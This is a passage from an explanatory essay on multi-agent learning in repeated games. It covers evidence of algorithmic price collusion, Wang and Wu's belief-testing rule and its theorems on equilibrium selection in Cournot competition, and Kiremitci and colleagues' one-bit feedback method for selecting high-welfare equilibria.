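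The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues, whose work Frick describes, found that margins rose by almost a third over about two years when nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but hardly changed when only one station did. This fits learned collusion, but firms rarely disclose how their software works, so outsiders usually can't check whether it conditions on past prices as the simulated firms do.

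### Choosing the equilibrium through the learning rule

In the pasture, the farmers' starting estimates decided whether they ended up cooperating or defecting. The Q-learning firms also settled on different prices in different sessions. Wang and Wu designed a learning rule whose long-run outcome doesn't depend on where the players start, in any Markov game that meets their conditions. Time is divided into epochs, and in each one every player does the following:

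1. It holds a belief about the mixed action each opponent uses in each state, and plays a smoothed best response to that belief for the whole epoch.
2. At the end, with some fixed probability, it tests whether the epoch's observations fit the belief.
3. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the player usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V).

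Here V is the discounted payoff the player expects under its belief, f is a positive increasing function chosen by the designer, and ξ is a small number between 0 and 1. Since ξ is below 1, a player that expects a low payoff is more likely to abandon a belief that is working.

For the farmers with one round of memory, mutual defection is worth 10 to each and the grim trigger 15. With f(V) = V − 9 and ξ = 0.1, a farmer whose belief passes the test draws a new belief with probability 1 in 10 under mutual defection and 1 in a million under the grim trigger. Suppose the farmers can settle only in these two places, and only one upheaval in 1,000 ends in cooperation. They would still spend about 99% of their epochs cooperating, because cooperation lasts 100,000 times as long as defection.

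Wang and Wu make this precise in their first theorem, which shows that as ξ goes to zero, the players spend almost all epochs at approximate stationary equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) among them. The lowest f(V) matters because one player that often draws new beliefs can disrupt all the others. When it draws a new belief, its policy changes, the others' beliefs can then fail their tests, and they all start searching again.

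If every player uses the same f, the rule therefore favours the equilibrium that is better for the worst-off player, even if the total payoff is lower. For example, it selects an equilibrium that gives two players 14 each over one that gives them 20 and 11. A designer can also give one player a lower f than the others, which makes that player give up more easily and steers the group towards the equilibria that player prefers.

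The second theorem is that, with the same learning parameters, remembering one more round never lowers the selected minimum of f(V). Players with the longer memory can ignore the oldest entry and play as they did before, so every settled outcome remains available and better ones may appear. The theorem applies to the payoffs that the players' beliefs predict, and actual payoffs could fall by a small amount that depends on how strict the tests are.

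### When collusion becomes inevitable

Wang and Wu then apply the rule to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, production is free, and two firms choose whole-number outputs. In the competitive equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. In the monopoly outcome, each produces 3 and earns 18, but either could earn 20 by switching to 4 or 5.

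The proof constructs a policy that makes restraint an equilibrium. After any signal that fits neither the cooperative nor the competitive outputs, the firms produce the competitive amounts for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. A firm that deviates here gains 2 once and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds of punishment are enough if γ + γ² exceeds 1, or γ is above about 0.62. The firms need to remember only two rounds. Since this policy is available, the rule must select a policy at least nearly as good for the lowest-earning firm.

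The third theorem concludes that in every long-run outcome, the lowest profit among the firms is above the lowest competitive profit. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of the best arrangement in which all produce the same amount. In the example, that is the monopoly outcome. Competitive play in every round is still an equilibrium, but the rule doesn't stay there. The theorem has several conditions:

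- The firms are patient enough and remember enough rounds.
- Each sees the others' outputs with little noise.
- Some combination of outputs gives every firm more than the competitive equilibrium does, and no firm has an equally good alternative to its competitive output.
- All firms use the same f, and someone sets the smoothing, the strictness of the tests and the other learning parameters to suit the game.

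This setting is far from how deployed pricing software works. To compute its best responses, each firm has to know how outputs determine its profit. All firms must hold their policies fixed during the same epochs and restart the game together many times to collect data on the opening rounds. Wang and Wu acknowledge these limits, and also that the number of possible records grows quickly with the length of memory. With two firms and 15 options each, there are 225 records for one round of memory, 50,625 for two and more than 11 million for three.

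The epochs may also have to be extremely long. A test has to check beliefs about every state, including what the neighbour does after a defection. To guarantee that no farmer can gain more than 1 in total by deviating, Wang and Wu's conditions limit the smoothing so tightly that a farmer using the grim trigger defects by chance only about once in a billion cooperative rounds. If the maximum gain is 0.1 instead of 1, this happens about once in 10⁹⁰ cooperative rounds. Until a chance defection happens, the neighbour has no evidence about the threat that keeps it cooperating.

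### Selecting good equilibria with one bit

Wang and Wu's players never communicate, but Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let each player broadcast a single bit, "content" or "discontent". The players use these bits to find the equilibrium with the highest social welfare, which the designer defines as a weighted sum of increasing functions of their payoffs. With equal weights, using the payoffs themselves maximises their total, while using their logarithms maximises their product, which penalises inequality.

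In each exploration phase, every player draws a deterministic stationary policy at random and follows it for a fixed number of rounds, with occasional random actions. Each player sees only the states and its own actions and payoffs, but because the others' policies are fixed, it can estimate both its payoff and the payoff of its best reply. If switching to the best reply would gain it more than a set tolerance, it signals discontent. Otherwise it signals content with probability ξ^(C − U), where U is its payoff, C is a constant at least as large as any payoff, and ξ is between 0 and 1. This is the version for plain payoffs with equal weights.

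The probability that everyone signals content is the product of these terms. Multiplying them adds their exponents, so this probability depends on the sum of the payoffs, even though the players never share their payoffs. In the original pasture with γ = 0.8, C = 15 and ξ = 0.9, two farmers who always cooperate each earn 15 starting from Rich and always signal content. Two who always defect each earn 4.29, and both signal content only about 10% of the time. Each farmer counts how often it used each policy in phases when everyone was content, then commits to the policy with the highest count.

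Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the expected welfare loss relative to the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from a term caused by random exploration. The theorem requires a single best equilibrium that is deterministic, a small enough ξ, and phases long enough for accurate estimates. Some games have no deterministic equilibrium unless the players accept a large loss from not playing their best reply.

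The method suits small games because it searches over whole policies. In simulations with three players, three states and three actions each, there were 19,683 combinations of policies. The players explored for a million phases of 200 or 250 rounds, and the policies they chose came close to the best welfare. But one of Calvano and colleagues' firms, with 15 prices and 225 records, has more than 10²⁶⁴ possible policies.
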